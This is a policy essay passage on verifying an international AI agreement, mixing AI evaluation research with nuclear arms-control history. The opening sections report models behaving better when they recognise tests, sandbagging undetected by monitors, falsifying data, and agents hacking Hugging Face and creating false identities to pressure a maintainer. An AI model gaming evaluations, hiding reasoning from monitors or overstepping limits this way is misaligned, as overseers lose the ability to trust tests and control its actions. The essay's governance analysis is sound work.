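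In 2025, researchers at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, measured the effect in two OpenAI models. For *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, they trained the models not to act covertly, for example by secretly breaking a rule. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent in one model and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent in the other. But the models' written reasoning also more often mentioned being tested. When the researchers manipulated that reasoning, the models acted covertly less often if they took the situation for a test and more often if they did not. The researchers could not rule out that the models improved partly because they had become better at spotting tests.

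Testers soon saw something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a publicly released model. Anthropic, Apollo and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) all found that it was much better than earlier models at recognising tests, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*. It generally behaved unusually well when it recognised a test.

The problem has since grown. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on testing and safety for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, describes significant evaluation awareness that the models do not always put into words. Anthropic also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned significantly more often than its predecessors that it was being tested. TNW's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Chinese models can detect safety tests too, so both states in the reference case would face the problem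 when testing each other's models.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the most detailed figures. Apollo had three days to test Astra, then OpenAI's most capable widely released model. Apollo concluded that, given the short testing period and Astra's awareness of being tested, the model's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment, meaning whether it reliably does what its developers intend. At a high setting for reasoning effort, Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1 per cent of samples, compared with 27.7 per cent for the older GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, the figure was 50.6 per cent. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, about one two-hundredth the rate of another predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which did so in 36 of 100.

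OpenAI has evidence that some of the improvement is real. It took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to coding agents (programs that use a model to carry out work by themselves) and reran the last step of each in a simulation with both models. An automated monitor flagged seriously unwanted behaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Mentions of being tested appeared in 9.6 per cent of Astra's cases and 2.8 per cent of Sol's, but when OpenAI excluded every case in which either model had made such a mention, Astra still had 57 per cent fewer flags.

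This check is sensible, but it can't remove cases in which a model recognised the simulation without writing that it had. The monitor also judged behaviour by reading the models' reasoning, and OpenAI reports in the same document that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. Some flags could therefore be missing because the monitor didn't detect the behaviour.

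A model's unspoken awareness of being tested is hard to measure, but Anthropic has tried by examining the model's internal activity while it runs. *Evaluation Awareness*, by hugobowne, summarises the results for Claude Mythos Preview. About 29 per cent of test transcripts showed internal signs that the model suspected a test. Of individual conversation turns, 6.5 per cent showed such signs without any written suspicion, and only 1.1 per cent contained a written suspicion. A tester who relied on the text would have noticed about one in seven of these turns.

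Test awareness may still have only a small effect on behaviour. When Anthropic suppressed internal signs of it in Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of bad behaviour increased modestly, according to system card passages discussed in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Mowshowitz, a blogger who is often critical of AI developers, agreed that awareness was not yet distorting the results much, though he expected later models to recognise tests more often and mention it less.

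In another OpenAI test, Astra never attacked decoy systems planted near a very hard hacking task, while Sol at its maximum setting did so 55.4 per cent of the time. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that Astra probably recognised the set-up, since in at least half of the cases it reasoned about how it would be graded. OpenAI thinks this reasoning was largely about whether the task was deliberately impossible. The critique adds that Astra may be choosing not to mention its awareness. That is possible, but no transcript could be evidence against recognition if both mentioning the set-up and not mentioning it are treated as signs of it.

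A rival government would also have reason to doubt Anthropic's test results. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out that the models grading the tests come largely from the same family as the model being tested, so they may share its assumptions. Inspectors could bring their own graders, but they would need access to the transcripts.

Making tests more realistic is difficult. AISI describes an agent that used the nature of its deployment and its knowledge of AISI's work to infer that it was in a test environment. Removing the revealing details might not help, because an unusually empty environment is also a clue.

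Tests are still useful when models can recognize them, because models often misbehave in them anyway. AISI checked five leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic for cheating in hacking exercises, and all five tried to get round the rules, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. A failed test is usually stronger evidence than a passed one, but evaluation awareness can make failures harder to interpret too. In an AISI simulation described in OpenAI's system card, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the targets might be fake. If it attacked only when it was right about that, the result would be weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real world. However, AISI notes that other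 developers' models had wrongly described real environments as simulated before taking forbidden actions.

When a government sees clean results, the number of tests matters less than how many the model mistook for real situations. Suppose a model would break a rule in 5 per cent of real situations. If it mistook all of 100 independent tests for real situations, there would be a 0.6 per cent chance that they would miss the problem. If it recognised half of them as tests and followed the rule in those, the chance would rise to 7.7 per cent. If it recognised them all and followed the rule each time, the tests would always miss the problem.

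If an agreement restricts models above a certain level of ability, the state that owns a model may also want it to score badly. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI reports that Astra, when instructed to underperform in tests, could do so without its monitors noticing. OpenAI gave that instruction as an experiment, but a government running a covert programme could give it to deceive inspectors. Inspectors who see only the model's answers may therefore underestimate its ability.

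### How long does it take to notice?

A violation that inspectors find after two years may have done its damage in the first month. In 2026, AI agents broke into or tried to manipulate real systems, and the time the organisations running them took to work out what had happened gives some idea of the delays.

The largest was an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's agents carried it out from 11 to 13 July, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, later investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

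Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, some of them dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). A case from AISI's own testing followed a week later. Dunton (2026) reports in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models had tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and had created false identities to pressure the person who approved changes.

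| Incident | When it happened | When the organisation running the agents learned of it | When others learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's misconfigured tests | From April 2026 | By 30 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face; OpenAI published a technical report in August |
| Agents in AISI's tests | Late July | Within about a week | By 6 August |

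In the Hugging Face case, the public learned of the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were behind it, even though OpenAI had the agents' logs and strong reasons to want to know. An inspector from another country would have less access and would depend on staff who might not want to help. The delays in the table are therefore probably shorter than an international regime could achieve when detecting a deliberate violation.

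The recorded delays also come only from incidents that someone discovered and disclosed. A table compiled in 2026 can't include a 2026 incident that takes two years to surface. If any such incidents exist, the true average delay must be longer than the recorded one.

A clean record is weaker evidence about its most recent part, because violations take time to discover. If a regime typically takes three months to discover a violation, three clean years are good evidence about the first two years and nine months but little evidence about the last three months. With that delay, inspectors might still discover a 100-day training run around the time it finished. But copying a finished model can take hours, so they would be much too late to stop it.

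A developer's monitoring can also be accurate about one activity and uninformative about another. On 24 July, six days before Anthropic disclosed the three break-ins, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported that monitoring of the model's internal use had found no malicious actions and no evasion of oversight. The monitoring had found attempts to get round safety or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the outputs it checked. These findings are consistent with the break-ins, which involved other models and took place during tests. But a government that read the card as a general assurance about Anthropic's models would have been mistaken. To judge how many attempts there might have been, it would also need to know how many outputs the company had checked, since 0.01 per cent of 100 million is 10,000.

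### Can a rule become too weak while everyone obeys it?

Even a well-chosen compute threshold becomes weaker as algorithms improve, because developers need less compute to reach a given level of capability. After a few years, both states could obey the threshold and still train models as capable as those the agreement was meant to prevent.

Estimates of how fast algorithms become more efficient vary widely. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, so efficiency grew almost threefold a year. The 95 per cent interval for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, equivalent to efficiency growth of about 5.3 to 1.8 times a year. A more recent estimate is about sixfold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) estimated that the computation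 needed to match an existing model falls by a factor of 16 to 60 a year.

These gains compound. The table shows how they would affect a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations that stayed fixed for two years. On the assumptions used earlier, about 29,000 H100s would need 100 days to reach the threshold at the start. The last column gives the number of H100s that could produce an equally capable model in 100 days two years later.

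| Yearly gain in efficiency | Gain after two years | H100s needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 times | 3,200 |
| 6 times | 36 times | 800 |
| 16 times | 256 times | 110 |
| 60 times | 3,600 times | 8 |

By the lowest estimate, a run just below the threshold would, after two years, be equivalent to nine times the computation the negotiators had in mind. By the highest, a single eight-chip server could do what once required a large data centre, and no regime based on counting chips could handle that.

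The high figures need to be read with care, however, because catching up is easier than going first. A developer who wants to match an existing model can copy published methods and train on the better model's answers. If an agreement prevents anyone from building a more capable model, developers have no such model to copy. The lower estimates are therefore a better guide to how soon a permitted run could reach a new and dangerous level of ability. The catch-up estimates are more relevant to whether small developers will soon be able to reproduce the strongest existing models. Some gains also work only at large scale, as discussed under hidden clusters, so a developer below a fixed threshold would benefit less than these averages suggest.

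Computation spent after the main training run adds to the problem. Developers can teach a finished model to use tools, have it attempt a problem many times and keep the best answer, or let it reason for longer. In *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*, Davidson and colleagues (2023) estimated how much extra training computation would have produced the same improvement as each of several such techniques. Most matched more than a fivefold increase, and some more than twentyfold, though the additional training they involved typically used less than 1 per cent as much computation as the original run. Multiplying the 36 in the table by a fivefold gain gives 180. This overstates the total if the two estimates count some of the same improvements, as they may when researchers measure efficiency on finished models. But an agreement that counted only the main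 training run would not limit these gains.

Governments can revise thresholds, but this is easier within one legal system than between rivals. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations is presumed to pose a systemic risk, and the European Commission can change that number as algorithms improve. A treaty amendment needs the consent of both states, and whichever is doing better under the old limit has a reason to delay. Governments can also drop national rules altogether. The United States introduced a reporting requirement at 10<sup>26</sup> operations in October 2023 and ended it in January 2025 by rescinding the executive order that contained it.

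Negotiators could instead agree at the start that the threshold will fall every year unless both sides vote to stop it, but they would have to guess the rate. If the limit fell threefold a year while efficiency grew sixfold a year, the effective compute of permitted runs would still quadruple in two years. A lower threshold also covers more developers and smaller sites, which are harder to find. If it were cut from 10<sup>26</sup> operations to a ninth of that, inspectors would have to look for clusters of 3,200 chips instead of 29,000.

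Another reply is that the threshold should decide only which models get a closer look. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) regard training computation as a good first filter because regulators can measure it early and cheaply, but argue that it should not by itself determine which precautions a developer must take. Tests of the model's abilities would inform that decision. This design is better than a fixed number alone, but it makes the regime depend on tests that a model may recognise or its owner may manipulate.

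Testing also gets more expensive as models improve. Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, simulated testers who wanted to know when AI systems could complete tasks that take a person about two weeks. In the data he used, tasks that took a person twice as long typically cost twice as much to test, so testers with a limited budget dropped the hardest tasks first. Testers who then tracked a weighted score, much as many current evaluations do, noticed late that a model had reached the two-week threshold, and sometimes never noticed. When they instead used a statistical method that estimates ability from the difficulty of each task, the delay disappeared even under tight budgets.

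That is encouraging, but the simulation assumed that the length of tasks AI systems can handle doubles about every seven months. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. During a six-month delay, task length would grow by a factor of 1.8 at the slower rate and by a factor of four at the faster rate. Annual tests would be too infrequent for an agreement that had to react before a model went much beyond the permitted level.

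Thresholds and tests can still correct each other, because it is hard to cheat both in the same way. An owner can tell a model to answer badly, but cannot so easily make the electricity bill for a large training run look small. If a declared run used 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and the resulting model scored no better than public models trained with a tenth as many, inspectors would have a reason to ask for its training records and retest it under conditions they chose.

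## How much uncertainty is acceptable, and who decides?

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, but they could not agree how many inspections to allow each year to look for secret ones. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had offered three, and the United States wanted seven. In April, President Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote to Khrushchev that this difference "should not be impossible to resolve" (U.S. Department of State, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, 1963). The governments never resolved it, and they also disagreed about how inspections should work. Mark Daley, chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, argues in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that each number was a political judgement about how much remaining uncertainty a government should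 accept.

### What seismology could and could not settle

An underground explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does, and seismologists could not always tell the two apart. In 1958 scientists from both sides concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons, about a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb (Burr and Montford, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, 2003). Smaller tests might go unnoticed. A state could also muffle a larger test by setting it off in a big enough underground cavity (cavity decoupling), though nobody knew how practical this would be. Inspectors could settle some of the doubtful cases with a visit if they went to the right place.

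American officials had originally wanted about twenty inspections a year, enough to check a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about a hundred such tremors. If the Soviet Union hid some tests among them and inspectors picked tremors at random, the sampling formula from the section on clean records gives the chance that the inspectors would visit at least one test site.

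| Inspections a year | One hidden test | Five hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 14% |
| 7 | 7% | 31% |
| 20 | 20% | 68% |

Real inspectors could have done better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, or worse by searching the right area and finding nothing. Seismologists could refine these figures, but they could not say whether a 31 per cent chance was enough to make a ban worthwhile. The United States also changed the number of inspections it asked for during the bargaining. Kennedy had told Khrushchev in an earlier letter that Washington had reduced its request from between twelve and twenty inspections to between eight and ten, and that he had hoped for a matching concession. Burr and Montford report that Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five if the two sides could agree on the arrangements.

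Khrushchev's objection was mostly about secrecy, not seismology. He said the West wanted to bring in spies, and he later wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". On 15 July 1963 he withdrew his offer, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note*. The negotiators turned to a ban on tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which each side could monitor from outside the other's territory. They left out underground tests, the one kind that seemed to require inspections, and signed the treaty on 5 August.

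Underground testing then became routine. Because the governments had failed to agree on how to prevent a few small secret tests, both could carry out as many large ones as they liked. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, had argued during the talks that the United States would run a greater risk without a comprehensive ban than with one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, disagreed, partly because they doubted verification and partly because they thought the country needed to keep testing to stay ahead in nuclear weapons. More inspections would therefore probably not have satisfied them.

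### From "adequate" to "effective"

The Congressional Research Service (1982) noted that American verification experts had come to avoid the word "verifiability" because it implied a certainty that nobody could attain. They asked instead whether verification was "adequate". Under Presidents Nixon, Ford and Carter, verification was adequate if American intelligence would detect any Soviet cheating that posed a significant military risk in time for the United States to respond effectively. SIPRI's 1985 study *The politics of verification* traces how officials used this standard to defend the SALT agreements, which limited long-range nuclear weapons.

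Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, argued that the Soviet Union faced a "double bind" because cheating small enough to go undetected would not matter, and cheating large enough to matter would be detected in time. For an AI agreement, the argument works only if inspectors can reliably find clusters smaller than the smallest dangerous one. Suppose a covert programme needs 500,000 H100e to be dangerous, and inspectors can reliably find anything above 200,000. The double bind holds at first. But if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a cluster of 167,000 could do the same work after one year, and inspectors might miss it. Missile negotiators did not face this problem because deployed missiles did not triple in power each year.

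The Reagan administration changed the verification standard from "adequate" to "effective". SIPRI's study interpreted this as a tougher standard, partly because officials now also wanted to prevent ambiguous situations. Yet Paul Nitze, a veteran arms negotiator, gave the Senate a definition close to the old one. If the other side exceeded a treaty's limits "in any militarily significant way", the United States should be able to detect the violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. Hafemeister (2005), in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, quotes this definition and Secretary of State James Baker's 1992 addition that verification should also reveal patterns of marginal violations, even if they posed no immediate risk.

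Nitze was speaking about the INF Treaty, and his standard was soon tested. In 1990 East Germany announced that it was getting rid of its SS-23 missiles, a type that the treaty required the Soviet Union to eliminate. Only then did the US government learn that the Soviet Union had passed 72 of them to three allies without declaring them. It accused the Soviet Union of negotiating in bad faith and found a probable violation. But the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty, so the undeclared ones made up only about 4 per cent of the total. The US government concluded that the treaty had strengthened Western security on balance, and it did not make the next arms agreement wait until the SS-23s were gone.

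### How large, how likely and how soon

Nitze's definition leaves "militarily significant" and "in time" to the judgement of whoever applies it. The IAEA sets more precise goals for itself, using a significant quantity (about one bomb's worth of material), a probability of detecting its loss, and a timeliness goal. The timeliness goal limits how long detection may take and depends on conversion time, the time needed to turn the material into a weapon's metal parts. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes a definition of conversion time that excludes transport and final assembly. The agency may accept slower detection in a state where it has concluded there is no undeclared material.

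| | Nuclear safeguards | An AI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| How large a violation? | Enough material for one bomb | The smallest hidden cluster or excess training run that would be dangerous |
| How likely must detection be? | A target probability for that quantity | A target probability for that cluster or run, wherever it is |
| How soon? | Before the state can make the material into weapon parts | Before breakout, with enough time left to respond |

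Suppose two governments want a 90 per cent chance of finding a covert programme with 500,000 H100e. They think its breakout time is three years and that they would need six months to respond, so they must find it within two and a half years. The regime in the earlier example, with a 60 per cent chance of detection each year and no blind spot, would just meet this goal. If breakout took only one year, inspectors would have six months to find the programme, and their chance of doing so would fall to 37 per cent. With the 30 per cent blind spot, the chance of detection could never exceed 70 per cent, however long breakout took.

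The hardest of the three questions is what to count as breakout, because AI has no obvious equivalent of one bomb. By the earlier estimates, a cluster of 500,000 H100e could cross a compute threshold within days but would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. A government therefore needs to detect breakout within days if it fears a single dangerous model, but has years to do so if it fears only a permanent shift in power.

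Governments could define a significant violation as a share of existing stocks. SIPRI's study describes such a proposal for a ban on producing material for nuclear weapons. Verification would be adequate if it had a reasonable chance of detecting secret production greater than 10 per cent of the American stockpile over ten years. Even 1 per cent of the stockpile each year was enough for at least 1,000 weapons. Brown warned that a president who accepted such a figure would probably end up on the front page of the *New York Times*. One per cent of the chips in the AI Futures scenario would likewise be about three times what xAI had at the end of 2025.

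The detection probability a government should require depends on whether it wants assurance or deterrence. SIPRI's study contrasts a government that wants 90 per cent assurance with one that thinks a 30 per cent chance of exposure would deter a cheat. Under the deterrence condition given earlier, 30 per cent is enough only if the gain from successful cheating is less than about 43 per cent of the loss from being caught. The IAEA's 2022 glossary calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable", so a government should be reluctant to accept a low detection probability solely because it expects that probability to deter cheating.

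### When should a government leave?

At a hearing on the SALT II treaty, a senator suggested that Mrs Brown would be suspicious if her husband told her he was "adequately faithful". Brown answered that it would "depend upon the alternative offered". Similarly, a government can judge an agreement with some residual risk only against the risk of having no agreement.

In the reference case, the chance that the rival had a covert programme was still about 3 per cent after three clean years, given the blind spot. Suppose such a programme would have a one-in-three chance of gaining a decisive advantage before anyone detected it. The residual risk is then 0.03 × 1/3, or 1 per cent. If the government thinks its rival would have a 5 per cent chance of gaining the same advantage in an open race, it should stay in the agreement. If it puts that chance at 0.5 per cent, it should leave, other things being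 equal.

The table gives the residual risk for other values. The sceptical official in the earlier example initially put the chance of a covert programme at 30 per cent, and lowered it to roughly 12 per cent after three clean years.

| Chance of a covert programme | Succeeds 1 time in 10 | Succeeds 1 time in 3 | Succeeds 2 times in 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.3% | 1% | 2% |
| 12% | 1.2% | 4% | 8% |
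| 30% | 3% | 10% | 20% |

If the risk without the agreement is 5 per cent, the government should leave only in the three cases where the residual risk is 8 per cent or more. If a covert programme would succeed one time in three, leaving becomes the better choice when the probability of such a programme passes 15 per cent. If that probability is 3 per cent, staying is always better, because even a programme that was certain to succeed would leave a risk of only 3 per cent. Officials who agree on the 5 per cent and 3 per cent figures therefore don't need to settle how good the rival's engineers are.

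The comparison assumes that losing to a secret programme is no worse than losing an open race. It could be worse, because a state that had kept to the agreement would have slowed its own work. If the government considers it twice as bad, it should double every figure in the table, and the choice changes at 7.5 per cent instead of 15.

An agreement can also collapse. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* points out that the AI Futures Project's own analysis gives Plan A roughly a 48 per cent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If a government faced the 1 per cent risk while the agreement lasted and the 5 per cent risk if it failed, its overall risk would be about 2.9 per cent. The government should still join, but more than four-fifths of that risk would come from collapse. Making the agreement last would then do more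 good than spending heavily to reduce doubt about cheating.

### Why a leader and a laggard may disagree

So far we have assumed that the government cares only about avoiding defeat, but a state that is ahead also gives up a chance of winning by staying in the agreement. Suppose the leader thinks an open race would give it a 60 per cent chance of a lasting advantage and its rival a 2 per cent chance. If the leader's risk of defeat under the agreement is 1 per cent, leaving would raise that risk by only one percentage point and give it a 60 per cent chance of victory. It should stay only if it values victory less than a sixtieth as much as it values avoiding defeat.

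The laggard's chances are the reverse. Leaving would raise its risk of defeat from 1 to 60 per cent in return for a 2 per cent chance of winning, so it should stay unless it values victory almost thirty times as highly as avoiding defeat. Two governments could therefore agree on every fact about verification and still disagree about whether a 1 per cent risk of defeat is acceptable.

A shared danger narrows the gap. If an open race also carried a 10 per cent chance of a disaster as bad for each state as defeat, and the agreement removed that risk, the leader would stay in as long as it valued victory no more than 18 per cent as much as avoiding defeat. If it also thought it had only a 15 per cent chance of a lasting advantage, that limit would rise to 73 per cent. Daley similarly thinks that reciprocal warning, a weaker bargain in which the states monitor each other's large training runs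 without capping them, is most plausible when neither side can be sure that a temporary lead will last. A leader confident of a permanent advantage would have little reason to accept monitoring, although a laggard might welcome it.

### What inspections give away

Two states may want an agreement and still fail to find a level of inspection they can both accept. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2020) identifies this as the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring has to reveal enough about a state's weapons to prove compliance, but not so much that it endangers the state's security. An agreement is possible only if the inspected state can safely allow the minimum access that the inspecting state requires. In 1963, Washington's minimum was perhaps five inspection visits a year, and Moscow's maximum was three.

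President Eisenhower's "Open Skies" proposal of 1955 shows why the inspected state's fear can be reasonable. He suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union photograph each other's territory from the air to reduce the fear of surprise attack. According to SIPRI's study, Washington genuinely feared such an attack. But the United States already had enough weapons for a first strike on Soviet nuclear forces, and mainly lacked accurate information about where the targets were. The photographs could have reassured American leaders or guided their bombers, and the Soviet Union refused. American companies had secrets too. William Colby, a former head of the CIA, doubted that the aircraft maker Lockheed would like to see Soviet colonels walking through its secret workshops.

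The trade-off is easier to manage for some technologies than for others. Daley draws on Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's comparison of missile silos with biotechnology. A silo is large, stays in one place and has no civilian use, so inspectors can count silos by satellite without revealing much else. A fermenter may make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and to find out which, an inspector must enter a factory full of commercial secrets. A data centre shares features with both. Its size and power supply are visible from outside, but the same chips may serve a public chatbot and an intelligence agency at different times. An inspector who reads the chip logs to check for a forbidden run could also learn how quickly the state can mobilise computing power and where its bottlenecks are.

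Better technology might let inspectors check compliance more reliably while seeing less private information. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues call the trade-off between verification and secrecy the central political challenge for some AI agreements, but they think a serious effort could make rules for data centres verifiable within a few years. One of their schemes would put special-purpose monitoring hardware in data centres and send its records to a separate data centre that both states had checked. Computers there would test the records against the rules without showing the private data to either government.

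Daley calls the general aim filterability, meaning that the inspected state should be able to verify what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, without having to trust their promise to ignore everything else. He cites recent work that reduced such leaks in six limited verification tasks, but considers it a conjecture that the approach would hold against a hostile state, and that caution seems right. Even a perfect filter would cover only the official channel, and an intelligence agency could combine what the filter let through with satellite images, job advertisements and power data.

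### Who sets the standard?

Technical experts can estimate how large a violation could escape inspectors, but they have no special authority to decide how large an undetected violation is acceptable. Daley takes this point from Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification. In the test-ban debate, opponents assumed that cavity decoupling would be easy and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as disqualifying. Supporters stressed the difficulty of digging the cavity and containing the blast, and the consequences for a state that got caught. Both sides made real technical claims, but science alone did not determine how much uncertainty either side would accept.

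Politicians sometimes settle the technical question as well. In 1987 six American agencies had to judge whether the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the size limit in a later treaty on underground tests, and they split three to three. Hafemeister, then the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing, recalls that the dispute was essentially about how to correct for the different geology of the American and Soviet test sites. President Reagan broke the tie by charging the Soviet Union with a "likely" violation. President George H. W. Bush withdrew the charge in 1990, after measurements at the Soviet site supported the three agencies that had not found a likely violation. Hafemeister believes that politics shaped Reagan's decision, because finding a violation made it easier to resist Soviet calls for a complete test ban.

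The president was only one of the people who had to be satisfied. A US treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, and Burr and Montford write that Kennedy's 1963 treaty would have been doomed if the Joint Chiefs had testified against it. The Chiefs supported it after the White House agreed to conditions that included better national monitoring. For an AI agreement, Daley adds laboratories, cloud companies and chipmakers, which would have to do much of the monitoring and have secrets of their own. In practice, the government may therefore have to meet the standard of the most sceptical group whose consent it needs.

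### Daley's loop

Daley adds the argument that these problems make one another worse. In the reference case, the inspected state might worry that hourly chip logs would reveal its laboratories' research schedule, and offer only monthly totals. A monthly total could conceal a short forbidden job, so legislators in the other country would insist on hourly logs, perhaps with surprise visits as well. The inspected state would then fear spying even more and offer less.

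Progress in AI can make agreement harder even as it improves detection. Better analysis helps inspectors find a hidden run in sparse data, but it also helps them extract secrets from data that once looked harmless, so the inspected state must consider what a rival's future systems might infer from records it hands over today. More efficient algorithms also make smaller runs dangerous, which gives sceptics a sound reason to ask for closer monitoring.

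Daley argues from incentives rather than measurement, and history suggests that the loop can stop. In March 1990 Soviet officials refused for ten days to let American inspectors X-ray missiles leaving a factory at Votkinsk, because they objected to the procedure. The Soviet Union accepted the procedure after the United States changed it. By then relations were improving quickly. SIPRI's study had argued five years earlier that the political climate changes attitudes to verification far more easily than the reverse.

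Daley hopes only to slow the loop. He wants independent teams to test ways of cheating before governments fix their positions, using threat models both sides agreed in advance. The teams would publish how uncertain their results were but keep the methods secret. New demands for access would then have to be based on tested evidence. He is encouraged by the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing the monitoring methods later used for the comprehensive test ban, but he doubts that AI can wait that long.

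### Is any gap too large?

Some critics think a rival's hidden programme could be so dangerous that no gap is tolerable. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, doubts that hostile states will limit capabilities they consider critical to their goals. It adds that the United States often keeps to an agreement long after its opponents have stopped. In the 1980s the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* argued that the risk of being caught had not deterred Soviet violations, and that many of them had mattered militarily.

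These objections are serious because, if correct, they change the numbers in the stay-or-leave calculation. If a rival is very likely to cheat and nobody will respond, the residual risk may well exceed the risk of an open race. But a larger potential loss doesn't by itself make every gap disqualifying, because a decisive defeat in the open race would be just as large. Someone who rejects a 1 per cent risk under an agreement needs to explain why the risk without one is smaller.

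A more extreme view cannot be tested. SIPRI's study quotes one sceptic's maxim: "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden." This would be true whether the Soviet Union had hidden a thousand missiles or none, so it is no evidence either way. A government that demands proof that no violation exists has in effect decided against any agreement.

Others suspect that many demands for certainty are meant to prevent agreement. Gerard Smith, who led the American team in the first SALT talks, wrote that President Nixon told the delegation to demand on-site inspection if the Soviet Union proposed a ban on missiles with several independently aimed warheads. Smith thought Nixon must have known that Moscow was unlikely to accept. SIPRI's study also cites an analysis of the Reagan administration's claim that nobody could verify a ban on anti-satellite weapons. The analysis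 concluded that many of the officials involved opposed any such ban. The Soviet Union used the same tactic when it proposed general disarmament plans that had no chance of success.

An objection can be correct even if the critic has a bad motive. Cavity decoupling was a real way to muffle nuclear tests, and a hidden computing cluster is a real possibility. Negotiators can sometimes learn a critic's motive by asking, before a test, what result would change the critic's mind. If the critic names a cluster size and a detection probability, engineers have a standard they can try to meet. A critic who raises the standard each time engineers meet it probably objects to the agreement itself.

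### Can monitoring give a state a reason to comply?

Friedman mainly criticizes Plan A's designers for treating a shared fear of AI as if it were a bargain. He argues that monitoring can show whether a state has broken a rule, but not why the state should keep accepting that rule as technology, leaders and relative power change. He thinks the plan's concessions to China, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up, would make it unacceptable in Washington. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Daley agrees that verification cannot create a common interest, and he assumes in his analysis that one exists.

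The criticism is right about why states would sign an agreement, but it understates what monitoring can do once they have signed. As the deterrence condition shows, a high enough chance of being caught can make cheating unattractive even to a state whose ambitions have not changed, but only if violations are penalised. If the other government acted on every violation it discovered, a 60 per cent detection probability would deter a state whose gain was less than one and a half times the loss. If it acted on only half of them, the gain would have to be less than three-quarters of the loss. Washington's slowness to act, which the National Institute for Public Policy complains about, therefore matters as much as the quality of the sensors.

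Daley would have the parties agree in advance on graduated consequences, such as tougher inspections or a suspension of access to each other's markets. Friedman would start with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side can reverse. Under his approach, each government would gain less at first but would also lose less if it misjudged the other's honesty.

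## How should confidence in compliance be stated?

A government that has decided how much doubt it can accept needs analysts to tell it how much doubt remains. Nuclear inspectors, the US State Department and American intelligence agencies each use their own standard wording for such judgements, and each leaves out something a reader would want to know.

### What the IAEA concludes

In its annual Safeguards Statement, the IAEA draws a narrower conclusion about some states and a broader one about others. The narrower conclusion covers only the nuclear material a state has declared, and means that inspectors found no indication that the state had diverted any of it from peaceful use. The "broader conclusion" is that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful activities. To draw it, the agency must also have found no sign of undeclared material or activities.

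*Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* (Nuclear Engineering International) reports that 137 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. For 2024, the IAEA drew the broader conclusion for 75 of them and only the narrower one for another 61. A 2026 EU statement lists 75 states with the broader conclusion and 63 still under evaluation. The IAEA is "no longer able to draw a safeguards conclusion" for a few states that have very little nuclear material and still have an old form of agreement that limits inspections (IAEA, 2025).

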